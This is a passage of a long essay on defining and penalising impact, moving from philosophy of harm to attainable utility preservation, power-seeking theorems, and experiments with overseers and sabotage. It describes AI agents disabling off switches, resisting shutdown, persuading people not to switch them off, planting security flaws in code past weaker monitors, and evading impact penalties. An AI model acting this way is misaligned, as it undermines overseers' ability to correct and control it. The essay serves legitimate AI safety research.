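A measure of power misses part of the harm of death, whatever scale it uses. Nagel's *Death* argues that if death is an evil, it is because of the loss of life, not the state of being dead. We value being alive, doing certain things and having certain experiences. "Zero power" describes the state of the dead person. To describe her loss, we have to compare her death with the life she would otherwise have had, which would have contained more than options. Suppose a dying woman can no longer do anything for herself but enjoys her family's company. Killing her a month early would take almost no power from her, even though she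 would have been glad to have that month.

Someone who defends power as a measure of impact can find support in Sen, who calls the ability to avoid premature death "a momentous capability" and uses life expectancy to compare countries by it. In 1984 South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. Strictly, life expectancy measures how long people live rather than how free they are to live, but Sen thinks it a fair guide to both because nearly everyone who can live longer does. On this view, death is the loss of the capability on which all the others depend, which explains why killing a healthy person is such a large impact but doesn't account for the case of the dying woman.

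Philosophers also disagree about whether death harms the person who dies. Epicurus thought it could not, because by then there is nobody left to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death describes the usual answer, *deprivationism*, which holds that death harms us by depriving us of goods. The entry notes that defenders of this view must explain when the harm occurs. Rubio (2021) argues that neither deprivationism nor any of its main rivals succeeds. An impact measure can avoid the question of timing by comparing the victim's prospects with and without the fatal event just before it happens, while the victim is still alive, but its designers must still decide which goods to include.

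People who never come to exist have no such moment. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 45 Chapter Summary*, Nagel holds that death takes away time we would have had, whereas our non-existence before birth deprives us of nothing. If he is right, a war that prevents a billion births takes nothing from the people who would have been born. Yet many people think a war with no survivors would be far worse than one with a few, mainly because it would end human history.

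An agent-relative theorist can reply that people alive today care about the human future, so its loss lowers their attainable utility. The size of the loss then depends on how much they care. Counting every possible person's missing options as a loss would avoid this, but it would also mean that any couple who decide against having a child have an enormous impact. People who will be born anyway are a simpler case. If a war poisons the soil for centuries, they will be able to do less, and a measure with a long enough horizon will count that.

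### A moss on an unvisited island

If the last patch of a rare moss died on an island nobody will ever visit, or damp destroyed a great painting in a vault nobody will ever open, no one's options would change, so the loss of power would be zero. A state-based measure would register both losses if its designer had included mosses and paintings in the list of features.

The reply given for the humans of Iniron also applies here. A botanist who wants the moss to survive is worse off by her own goals when it dies, even if she could never have reached it. The objection that the loss would matter even if nobody cared is hard to test, because the people who raise it do care. When we imagine the moss dying in a world where nobody values it, we still judge that world with our own concern for mosses.

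This shows only that judgements about the moss can't easily decide between the two families of definition. I would not take it as proof that nothing matters apart from agents. The moss is a more definite problem for a measure of power. If the botanist cares about the moss but has no other stake in it, its death is pure value impact, and an average over random goals will barely change.

### Is it good to have options?

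The cases so far concern losses that don't reduce people's options. Losing options also may not always be a loss. By the usual economic measure, Jill lost nothing when she could no longer become a teacher, because she was certain to prefer engineering.

Sen disagrees with this approach and contrasts fasting with starving. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. If somebody takes away the faster's food, she eats no less than before, but she can no longer fast. Sen suggests describing what a person does together with what she could have done instead, so that choosing x from a large set differs from choosing x from a small one. He says he might choose *The Times* over other newspapers, but if the government banned all the others, he might prefer to read one of those, or none.

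This suggestion fits easily into attainable utility. If the person's goal is to fast, removing the food makes her goal unattainable, so the impact is large. But the suggestion makes option sets harder to count, because removing one option changes all the others.

Sen also gives a case where a measure of options does better than a measure of satisfaction. A disabled man who has come to terms with his condition may take pleasure in small things and report that he is content. A measure of his capabilities would register that he cannot move about freely, which a measure of his happiness would miss. Sen accepts that different capabilities must be weighed against each other, and that this is a value judgement.

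In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), the political philosopher Ian Carter distinguishes the value of being free to do a particular thing from freedom's *non-specific* value, which doesn't depend on what one is free to do. If freedom has non-specific value, it makes sense to ask how much freedom someone has overall, and the answer should not depend on how good her options are. If it did, Carter argues, we would only be measuring the value of the options and calling it freedom.

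Carter's distinction is close to Turner's. A change in non-specific value resembles objective impact, while a change in the value of particular freedoms resembles value impact. Both distinctions face the same difficulty. The economist Robert Sugden objected that how much action is open to a person cannot be measured in a value-neutral way. Carter replied that the measure only has to be *value-free*, meaning its definition contains no ethical terms. People may still have ethical reasons for choosing it, such as a reason to focus on the physical extent of the available actions. This is a fair defence of his measure of freedom, and it would work equally well for a measure of power. But Carter thereby concedes that somebody's values lie behind the choice of metric. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* rejects Carter's premise, arguing that freedom enables people to do valuable things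 but adds no value of its own.

Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, also denies that choice is valuable for its own sake. He argues that its value would have to meet five conditions that cannot all hold, and his insurance example is enough to show the conflict.

1. Rational people can differ over whether to buy insurance or go without, so a choice between the two is better, as freedom of choice, than being forced to buy.
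2. Offering free insurance as well doesn't make that freedom worse.
3. Every rational person prefers free insurance to both alternatives, so having all three options is no better, as freedom of choice, than having free insurance alone.
4. Being forced to take free insurance is therefore better, as freedom of choice, than being forced to buy insurance.
5. But neither situation offers any choice, so neither can be better in that respect.

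The remaining condition links the steps by requiring that such comparisons carry over from one to the next. Measures of power avoid the contradiction by violating one condition or another. Counting options contradicts step 3, because three options always count for more than one. POWER contradicts step 5 if it averages over goals that a rational person might have, because free insurance then has a higher expected reward than insurance one has to pay for.

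If Gustafsson is right, options can still be useful for almost any purpose, as cash is, and an impact measure requires only that. But then there is no reason to count losing an option as a loss to someone who certainly would never have wanted it.

More options can even make a person worse off. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued against the assumption that anyone who dislikes a new option can just ignore it in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). Green's *Dworkin on Choice* discusses one of Dworkin's cases, in which a prenatal test and legal abortion give parents a choice about having a child with a known condition. Many people find the choice terrifying. It may also bring social pressure from both sides, and other people may feel less responsible for helping the family if the parents could have chosen otherwise. A colleague of Green's proposed a starker case, *Sophie's Choice*, in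 which a camp officer makes a mother choose which of her two children will die. If power is measured by counting options, she has more of it than a mother whose child the officer picks himself.

Before the test existed, parents could have a child without having decided whether to have *this* child. On Sen's way of describing options, the test replaces that option with two others, deciding to have this child and deciding not to, and the parents may have preferred the original. A measure of attainable utility can reflect their loss if we know what they want, but counting options would show a gain, because the number rises from one to two.

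### A dictator and a destroyed city

A new dictator gains a great deal of power, and the people of a destroyed city lose theirs along with their homes or lives. Both events have impact in the descriptive sense, because each matters a great deal to somebody. If the dictator had instead gained the same abilities on an empty island by finding a store of useful machines, the change for him would be just as large, but hardly anyone would consider it as important as the destruction of the city.

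The coup is alarming mostly because of what it does to everyone else. On the night the coup's leader takes over, citizens lose whatever they could count on before, even if he hasn't yet given an order. That loss is impact in the same sense as the city's destruction, although it may be easier to reverse. If he is overthrown the next morning, the citizens may get everything back.

An unweighted total can hide this. The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that nobody can increase or reduce the total freedom of a given group, so a coup would only move freedom from one person to another. On that view, if impact were the change in the total, every coup would have zero impact. Carter disagrees, arguing that the total also depends on scarcity, how property rights work and how willing people are to cooperate. Even if Steiner were right, the citizens' loss would still matter a great deal to them.

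### Impact, harm and wrongdoing

An impact can be welcome or unwelcome, while a harm leaves somebody worse off. Philosophers most often explain harm by the *counterfactual comparative account*. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, state it roughly as follows: an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off without it. They turn this into a number by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving a placebo:

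harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)), given what actually happened

U is the person's utility, and benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The paper's example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, because half of the 40% whom treatment 1 doesn't cure recover anyway. But half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while treatment 1's is 0.

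| | Patients saved (benefit) | Patients killed who would have lived (harm) | Net gain | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Richens and colleagues prove that the net gain in expected utility always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. A measure of expected power works like the net gain, so if a living patient can achieve 4 goals and a dead one none, both treatments raise the expected number from 2 to 3.2. An impact measure that ignored whether changes were good or bad would correspond to the last column. It would rank treatment 2 as the bigger intervention, but give lives saved and lives lost equal weight. Richens and colleagues instead subtract an extra λ times the harm from the utility, so any λ above 0 favours treatment 1, which they say doctors also prefer.

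This formula counts pain as a harm if the patient's utility function does. Applying it requires knowing that utility function. It also requires a causal model, because outcome data alone, however much is collected, cannot show what would have happened to a particular patient without treatment.

Comparing an outcome with a default can miss harm when something else would have done the damage anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for a rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill the refugees, who would therefore have died either way. A simple comparison with inaction shows no harm, and an impact measure with an inaction baseline registers no impact.

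Most people think the drone harmed the refugees. Beckers and colleagues agree, because their definition of causation allows some facts to be held fixed as they actually happened. The rebels' attack killed nobody, because the bomb came first. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. On their account, an event harms a person if it causes the person's utility to fall below a *default utility*, a standard that may vary with the context.

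Someone still has to set the default. Two people may disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life, and Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default. They regard that as a merit of their definition, which shows where the disagreement lies but not how to settle it. The philosopher Ben Bradley called the concept of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Designers who choose a baseline for measuring impact face much the same question, even though impact may seem a clearer concept than harm.

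Badness and wrongness are also distinct from impact and from each other. A pandemic that harms millions is bad, but the virus does nothing wrong. An assassin whose gun jams acts wrongly, even though he may have no impact on anyone. A surgeon who removes a leg with the patient's consent has a large impact on him but may do him no harm overall. A measure of impact that matched our moral judgments in all these cases would have to include a theory of consent and intention, and nobody has proposed such a measure.

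People can also lose power without being harmed. Citizens under a kind ruler who is not bound by law may live as well as before. Yang and colleagues therefore present their measure of a bystander's lost influence as a complement to measures of harm, which may not detect that loss.

### A big deal to whom?

If a nuclear war on Earth leaves a Pebblehoarder no worse off, an agent-relative definition gives the war no impact on that Pebblehoarder. In his notes to the post on world states, TurnTrout argues that impact is "subjectively objective" in the way that probability is, so the war can still be a big deal and its size is not a matter of opinion.

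Once we fix an agent's goals and situation, there is a fact about how much the war changes what that agent can attain. A candidate who dismisses the war because she has a bunker, without knowing that the bunker has no food, is mistaken about the war's impact on her. Probability works in a similar way. If a card lies face down and you have glimpsed that it is red, the probability that it is a heart is 1/2 for you and 1/4 for someone who saw nothing, but neither of you can choose your own probability.

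So the view is not arbitrary, but the analogy with probability is limited. If one person knows that a card is red and tells another, their probabilities should agree. A human and a Pebblehoarder can share everything they know and still disagree about how big a deal the war is, because they want different things. The theory doesn't imply that the Pebblehoarder is missing anything. Someone who believes that every rational being has reason to care about the deaths of millions will find this unsatisfying, but Turner's claim is compatible with that belief, because it is about what is a big deal to whom.

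Suppose the war kills every human, and only Pebblehoarders remain. If the definition allowed only the standpoints of agents who still exist, human extinction would stop being a big deal the day after it happened. It is more sensible to say that it was an enormous event for the people it killed, and that this remains true after they are gone. "The war is no big deal" is therefore incomplete without a standpoint, just as "the shop is on the left" is. People usually leave the standpoint out because they share it.

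### A theory of one kind of catastrophe

Someone who defends power as a measure of impact can accept most of these counterexamples and reply that it was never meant to measure harm. Turner's method for building safer AI aims only to prevent catastrophic disempowerment. In the comments on the post about world states, he wrote that such an AI would not obstruct people's ability to get what they want, but would not make a special effort to empower them either.

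This retreat is reasonable, but it gives something up, which is easy to hide. Attainable utility, judged by a person's own goals, is the descriptive theory. It accounts fairly well for pain, fasting and the pill, but less well for infants and people who will never be born. Power averaged over many goals is the narrower quantity, and it misses pain almost entirely. A defender who uses the descriptive theory to answer the counterexamples can't then use the narrower quantity in a machine as if it answered them too.

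A measure of power covers much of what people fear from AI. Extinction, mass imprisonment and the seizure of a government all destroy the power of the people they affect. People who keep their power can also act against other harms. For example, an AI that manages farms might treat hens cruelly without affecting any human's options, and humans could still order it to stop. But they would first have to find out and care enough to act, and by then the hens would already have suffered.

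## Building the definition into an AI agent

Someone who defines impact as changes in what people can achieve might want to tell an AI agent, "Do not reduce our power." Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces this instruction with "Do not change your own power", because an AI agent's abilities are easier to measure than people's. Turner has defended this replacement with one argument about accidents such as broken vases and another about the loss of human control.

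*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) makes the argument about accidents by treating the design of a goal as a process with several rounds. Designers write a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct it when they see a mistake. A correction is enough if a factory robot drives to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot wrecks expensive equipment on the way and can no longer do what the designers really wanted. Nobody can tell the robot the right goal in advance, but the abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. A robot that stays able to pursue some arbitrary goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one.

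Turner said on AXRP that an AUP agent with nobody to correct it would keep pursuing a modest version of the wrong goal.

### Bad goals and power-seeking

The argument about losing control rests on what Turner calls the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*. According to this conjecture, when a machine's goal does not match what people want, the best plan for achieving that goal tends to be catastrophic because the goal gives the machine an incentive to seek power.

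Turner said on AXRP that he wanted the idea to explain why a slightly wrong goal would lead to everyone dying. He thought Goodhart's law, the tendency for optimising a proxy to serve the real goal badly, explained only why the results would be disappointing. Power-seeking would explain the deaths, since machines with very different goals could all use the resources and control that people now have. A designer could then prevent most catastrophes by removing the incentive to gain power.

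By the end of *Reframing Impact*, Turner was 70% confident in the conjecture. The conjecture allows for exceptions, such as a goal that rewards a catastrophe directly. It is also less reassuring about a machine that already has a lot of power, since a machine that commands an army doesn't need more power to start a war.

Turner's dissertation supports part of the conjecture with theorems showing that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. In a simple case, an agent chooses between shutdown and three other lasting outcomes. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, staying on is best for three quarters of goals. With 99 other outcomes, it is best for 99%. The dissertation extends the results from optimal agents to many other decision procedures, and shows that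 the share of power-seeking cases grows with the power at stake.

The theorems don't show that agents always maximise power. In an example Turner gave on AXRP, you have a device that can teleport you anywhere on Earth except one place, and you could spend a moment upgrading it to reach that place too. The upgrade would increase your power, but for most destinations it would only waste time.

Thorstad's objections to counting goals and outcomes also apply here. Tarsney adds that the existing theorems rely on fairly specific assumptions about goals and environments, such as an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards. He also reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some things are useful for almost any goal but doubts that power is one of them. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim about power. He says that predicting a catastrophe from it requires two further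 premises: that designers cannot be confident they have trained the tendency away, and that a superhuman agent that values power would be disastrous. The theorems don't address either premise.

### The penalty step by step

An AUP agent has a task reward R, a do-nothing action ∅ and a list of n auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is how well it could do at auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. Turner and colleagues define

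PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_n(s, a) − Q_n(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Q_n(s, ∅)

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

Dividing the penalty by the scale makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. If a designer multiplied every auxiliary reward by ten, the penalty and the scale would both grow tenfold, so their ratio would stay the same and the agent would behave as before.

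Suppose the robot with the box is right in front of the vase, and γ = 0.9. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact. The other gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends at its charger, which is two steps away. If the robot does nothing for the current action, it can attain 10 on the vase goal and 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 on the charger goal, counting rewards from the end of that action. Stepping forward breaks the vase and takes the robot one step further from the charger. Stepping aside leaves the vase intact and takes the robot one step closer.

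| Action | Vase goal | Charger goal | Penalty | Penalty divided by scale (18.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step forward | 0 | 7.29 | 10 + 0.81 = 10.81 | 0.60 |
| Step aside | 10 | 9 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.05 |

From here the straight route takes two steps, so the delivery is worth 0.9, while a delivery by the detour takes four steps and is worth about 0.73. If we ignore penalties on later steps, the robot takes the detour when λ is above about 0.31. With λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the straight route is worth 0.50 after the penalty and the detour 0.70.

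The robot receives a small penalty for getting closer to its charger, although nobody would mind. AUP penalizes gains in ability because an agent about to be switched off gains ability by preventing the shutdown.

In this example, one of the goals involves the vase. The 2019 experiments instead used random goals, each of which assigned every state of the world a random reward between 0 and 1. Breaking something then affects every goal that happens to give high rewards to states in which it is intact.

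### Five small worlds and a larger one

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few square cells. The agent had at most 20 steps, and at each step it could move in one of four directions or do nothing. They compared AUP with relative reachability, the measure of lost access to states, and with an agent that had no impact penalty.

| World | What the agent should not do | AUP | Relative reachability | Plain agent |
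|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Push a crate into a corner for good | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Damage | Bump into a person walking back and forth | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Correction | Disable its off switch | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Interference | Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

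The agents had 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough. This was the most surprising result because it suggests that a designer can protect the crate without mentioning it.

The table's comparison with relative reachability is weaker evidence about the choice between agent-relative and state-based definitions than it might appear. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it counted only losses, and the conveyor-belt test because its baseline was the world in which the agent had never acted. Versions of AUP with the same choices failed the same tests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains. They also note that it passes the conveyor-belt test if it doesn't discount the time needed to reach a state.

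A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without a model of its world, failed the off-switch test as well. It looked only one step ahead, and an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, so the penalty is 1. The successful version used a model to look further ahead, to a point where the inactive agent would already be off, which makes the penalty close to 250.

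The worlds were also artificial in that reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. Finishing the task therefore incurred a penalty equal to the whole scale. This left the agent with a reward of 1 − λ, so it never finished when λ was above 1.

In December 2019, *SafeLife 1.0* introduced a harder test. SafeLife is a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. According to the paper, relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

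Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did this for AUP the following year in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They tested it on four SafeLife tasks with only one auxiliary goal. The agent completed the tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. Turner said on AXRP that they made the goal by training a network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which they used as the goal's reward. He also said the AUP agent sometimes did better at the task than an agent trained only on the task.

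A single number cannot contain much information about what people value, so this is good evidence that auxiliary goals don't need to describe human values in a world like SafeLife. It is weaker evidence about offices and cities, where many more of the possible changes matter to nobody.

### Adjusting λ during use

In these experiments λ stayed fixed during use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it as the agent works. In their method, one model proposes several actions and scores their usefulness. Weaker models, called overseers, then score each action for qualities such as safety. The penalty has the same form as AUP's, but with overseers' scores in place of attainable utilities: it adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default. After each action, the system learns whether the action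 did harm and updates λ:

next λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the share of harmful actions that the designer will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. So 19 harmless actions cancel out one harmful one, which keeps the rate of harmful actions near one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate cannot exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided the default is always harmless and every other action gets some penalty.

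The main test used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, with low, medium and high effort. The low-effort patch was the default. About half the time, the experimenters secretly told Sonnet to plant a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten overseers, all copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

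| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but the overseers contributed little. Suppose a designer ignored them and used a weighted coin, choosing the high-effort patch 9% of the time and the low-effort patch otherwise. About 5% of the chosen patches would have a planted flaw, and the patches would solve about 13.5% of issues, less than one percentage point below the method's result. If the coin were weighted to give a flaw rate of 21%, the patches would solve about 18.5% of issues, compared with 19.7% for the method. So most of the control over the flaw rate seems to have come from adjusting λ, not from the overseers' ability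 to spot flaws.

The adjustment helped when conditions changed. In another run, the experimenters raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through. With a 5% target, the method let through 6.1% during the 80% phase, compared with 18.2% for an adjustable majority vote among the overseers.

The overseers seem to have helped more in two text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tracks violations such as deception and theft. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target cut the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. Choosing randomly between the cautious and the unrestricted agent would have kept about 69% at the same violation rate. These games have no do-nothing action, so the default was whichever action had the fewest violations.

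Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In a 70-step summer trial, AUP with λ fixed at 0.2 did more harm than the adjusted version, 88 against 61, and spent longer standing still. In winter, fixed AUP did less harm, 19 against 55, but visited 19 cells instead of 36. Overman and Bayati think the extra exploration was worth the extra winter harm. A designer who cares most about avoiding harm might prefer the fixed penalty in winter.

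Overman and Bayati's method keeps AUP's formula but drops its definition of impact. An overseer judges whether a patch is suspicious, not what anyone can achieve. The method also requires somebody to be able to recognise harm soon after it happens, whereas impact measures were meant to prevent harms that nobody had listed. They acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious after a failure, which doesn't help if the first failure is fatal.

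### Other safeguards for today's agents

Several other recent safeguards for language-model agents use permissions, rules and records rather than attainable utility. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one system that gives each action the fewest permissions it needs, and another that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory.

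*RLVP* (2026) trains agents with a separate penalty for breaking rules while they work on a task, for example by changing a record without reading it first. After this training, nearly all episodes in simulated administration and customer-service tasks were free of violations, and the success rate stayed high. This works for rules that a designer can write down and check, so it is closer to the older method of listing forbidden harms than to AUP.

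*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects for insuring AI agents, using both state-based and agent-relative criteria. A contract lists the outside records that count, such as ledgers, databases and security permissions. An action has a side effect if it changes what is likely to happen to one of those records, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot quickly and cheaply undo the change by itself. Sending an email is a side effect, but private reasoning is not. The list of records is state-based, while the condition about undoing the change is agent-relative because it depends on what the agent can do.

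Some newer designs stay closer to AUP but alter whose interests it protects or which effects count. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same stepwise inaction baseline but aims to penalize only negative effects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) is inspired by Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. It points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. Its method first checks whether each action is acceptable for whoever it affects, then uses another objective to choose among the actions that pass.

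### Choosing the goals and the strength of the penalty

AUP's penalty depends on what its random goals are about. On AXRP, Filan asked about a room full of gas, in which people care about the temperature and pressure but not about the position of each molecule. Krakovna similarly worried that random goals in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Walking across a room and setting fire to it would both rearrange the molecules completely. If goals about molecules dominated the penalty, it might be about the same for both actions, and then no choice of λ would allow the walk and prevent the fire.

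Turner replied to Filan that auxiliary goals should use the same terms as the task. If a robot's task is about boxes and rooms, its auxiliary goals should be too. This seems workable for a warehouse, but the designer must still choose the terms, as with a state-based distance. The choice is easier with auxiliary goals because the designer doesn't have to say which changes are bad or how many points to deduct for each.

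Even if an agent cannot evade the penalty by passing power to another system, designers must still decide how severe the penalty should be. Suppose a reasonable plan earns 0.5 and has an impact of 1, while a catastrophic plan earns 1 and has an impact of 10. If the penalty's weight, λ, is above 0.5, the agent does nothing. Between about 0.06 and 0.5 it chooses the reasonable plan, and below that it chooses the catastrophic one. Turner advised starting with a severe penalty and easing it slowly until the agent does something useful. In this example, the agent would choose the reasonable plan long before the penalty was low enough to allow the catastrophic one.

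By 2021 he doubted that competing companies would stop there. A company that eased the penalty a little more than its rivals could get more work out of its machines. If 20 companies each made this decision independently, with a 5% chance of easing the penalty too far, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Companies have the same incentive to weaken any safeguard that reduces performance, so this is more an argument for common limits than against AUP in particular. But an adjustable penalty is especially easy to weaken a little at a time.

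### Useless or unconstrained?

Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more basic objection on the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast. He expected that an AI capable enough to be useful would find a way around any definition of impact, and that a penalty strict enough to prevent this would make the AI useless. He compared impact penalties to adding edge detectors to an image classifier to protect it from deliberately misleading images, an approach he considered backwards.

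Rohin Shah agreed that a perfect optimiser could get around the penalty. But he thought that in practice, seizing resources and resisting shutdown look very different from ordinary activities such as running a company, so a measure might separate them. Shlegeris suggested that if so, one could simply ask people to rate how suspicious plans look and reject the most suspicious ones.

Later experiments have not settled the question. The agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife were too weak to look for clever ways around a penalty. In the software test, an agent held to a 5% flaw rate solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than the cautious default, which looks like a case of Shlegeris's useless agent. But the experimenters had put flaws only in the high-effort patches, so avoiding flaws often meant giving up the most thorough work. Shah's claim was about tasks where useful work and dangerous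 behaviour are easier to tell apart. A fair test would need a capable agent that could finish a long task either by ordinary means or by acquiring far more access and resources than the task requires.

Shlegeris also doubted that designers could install such a penalty. Measuring how well an AI could achieve other goals seems to require access to its beliefs and its goal, and he didn't expect future systems to store either separately. He thought that designers who understood a system well enough to find them would no longer need the penalty. Shah suggested telling the system in ordinary language to pursue X without changing its ability to pursue Y and Z. Today's language models can take such an instruction, but they may not follow it. Shah conceded that impact researchers had not thought much about *inner alignment*, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its designers specified.

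### Turner's later doubts

At the end of *Reframing Impact*, Turner was 85% confident that an idealised form of AUP would prevent catastrophes if his conjecture was true. For superhuman machines, he had come to prefer penalising a machine for becoming more able to achieve its own main goal, rather than using random auxiliary goals. He was 65% confident that this was the better approach. A machine could still make paperclips under this penalty, but taking over a country to make more of them would greatly increase its ability and so incur a large penalty.

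A year later, he said on AXRP that he was much less excited about using impact measures to control very powerful AI, though he still saw a use for them in stopping ordinary robots from breaking things. Besides the competitive pressure, he pointed out that AUP doesn't address inner alignment, which he considered the more pressing problem. He was also leaning towards the view that no clean formula could stop a machine that maximises a goal from seeking power. He thought very few goals would have a safe outcome as their maximum, and maximising a goal seemed to him the wrong way to describe the behaviour people want from such a machine.

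He was also cautious about what the off-switch result showed. AUP can make an agent accept being switched off, but it does little to stop the agent from persuading people that they don't want to switch it off, unless the agent does so to gain power. He said nobody should call a capable AUP agent *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it. In his 2022 dissertation, Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says the dissertation does not offer a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

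Since then, Turner has also rejected an assumption behind his early work, that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. He now thinks that rewards during training strengthen some of a system's tendencies and weaken others, and that the system need not end up wanting reward. If that is right, subtracting an impact penalty from the reward doesn't make preserving options one of the agent's aims. The penalty may still train cautious habits, but designers would have to test whether those habits persist in situations the training didn't cover.
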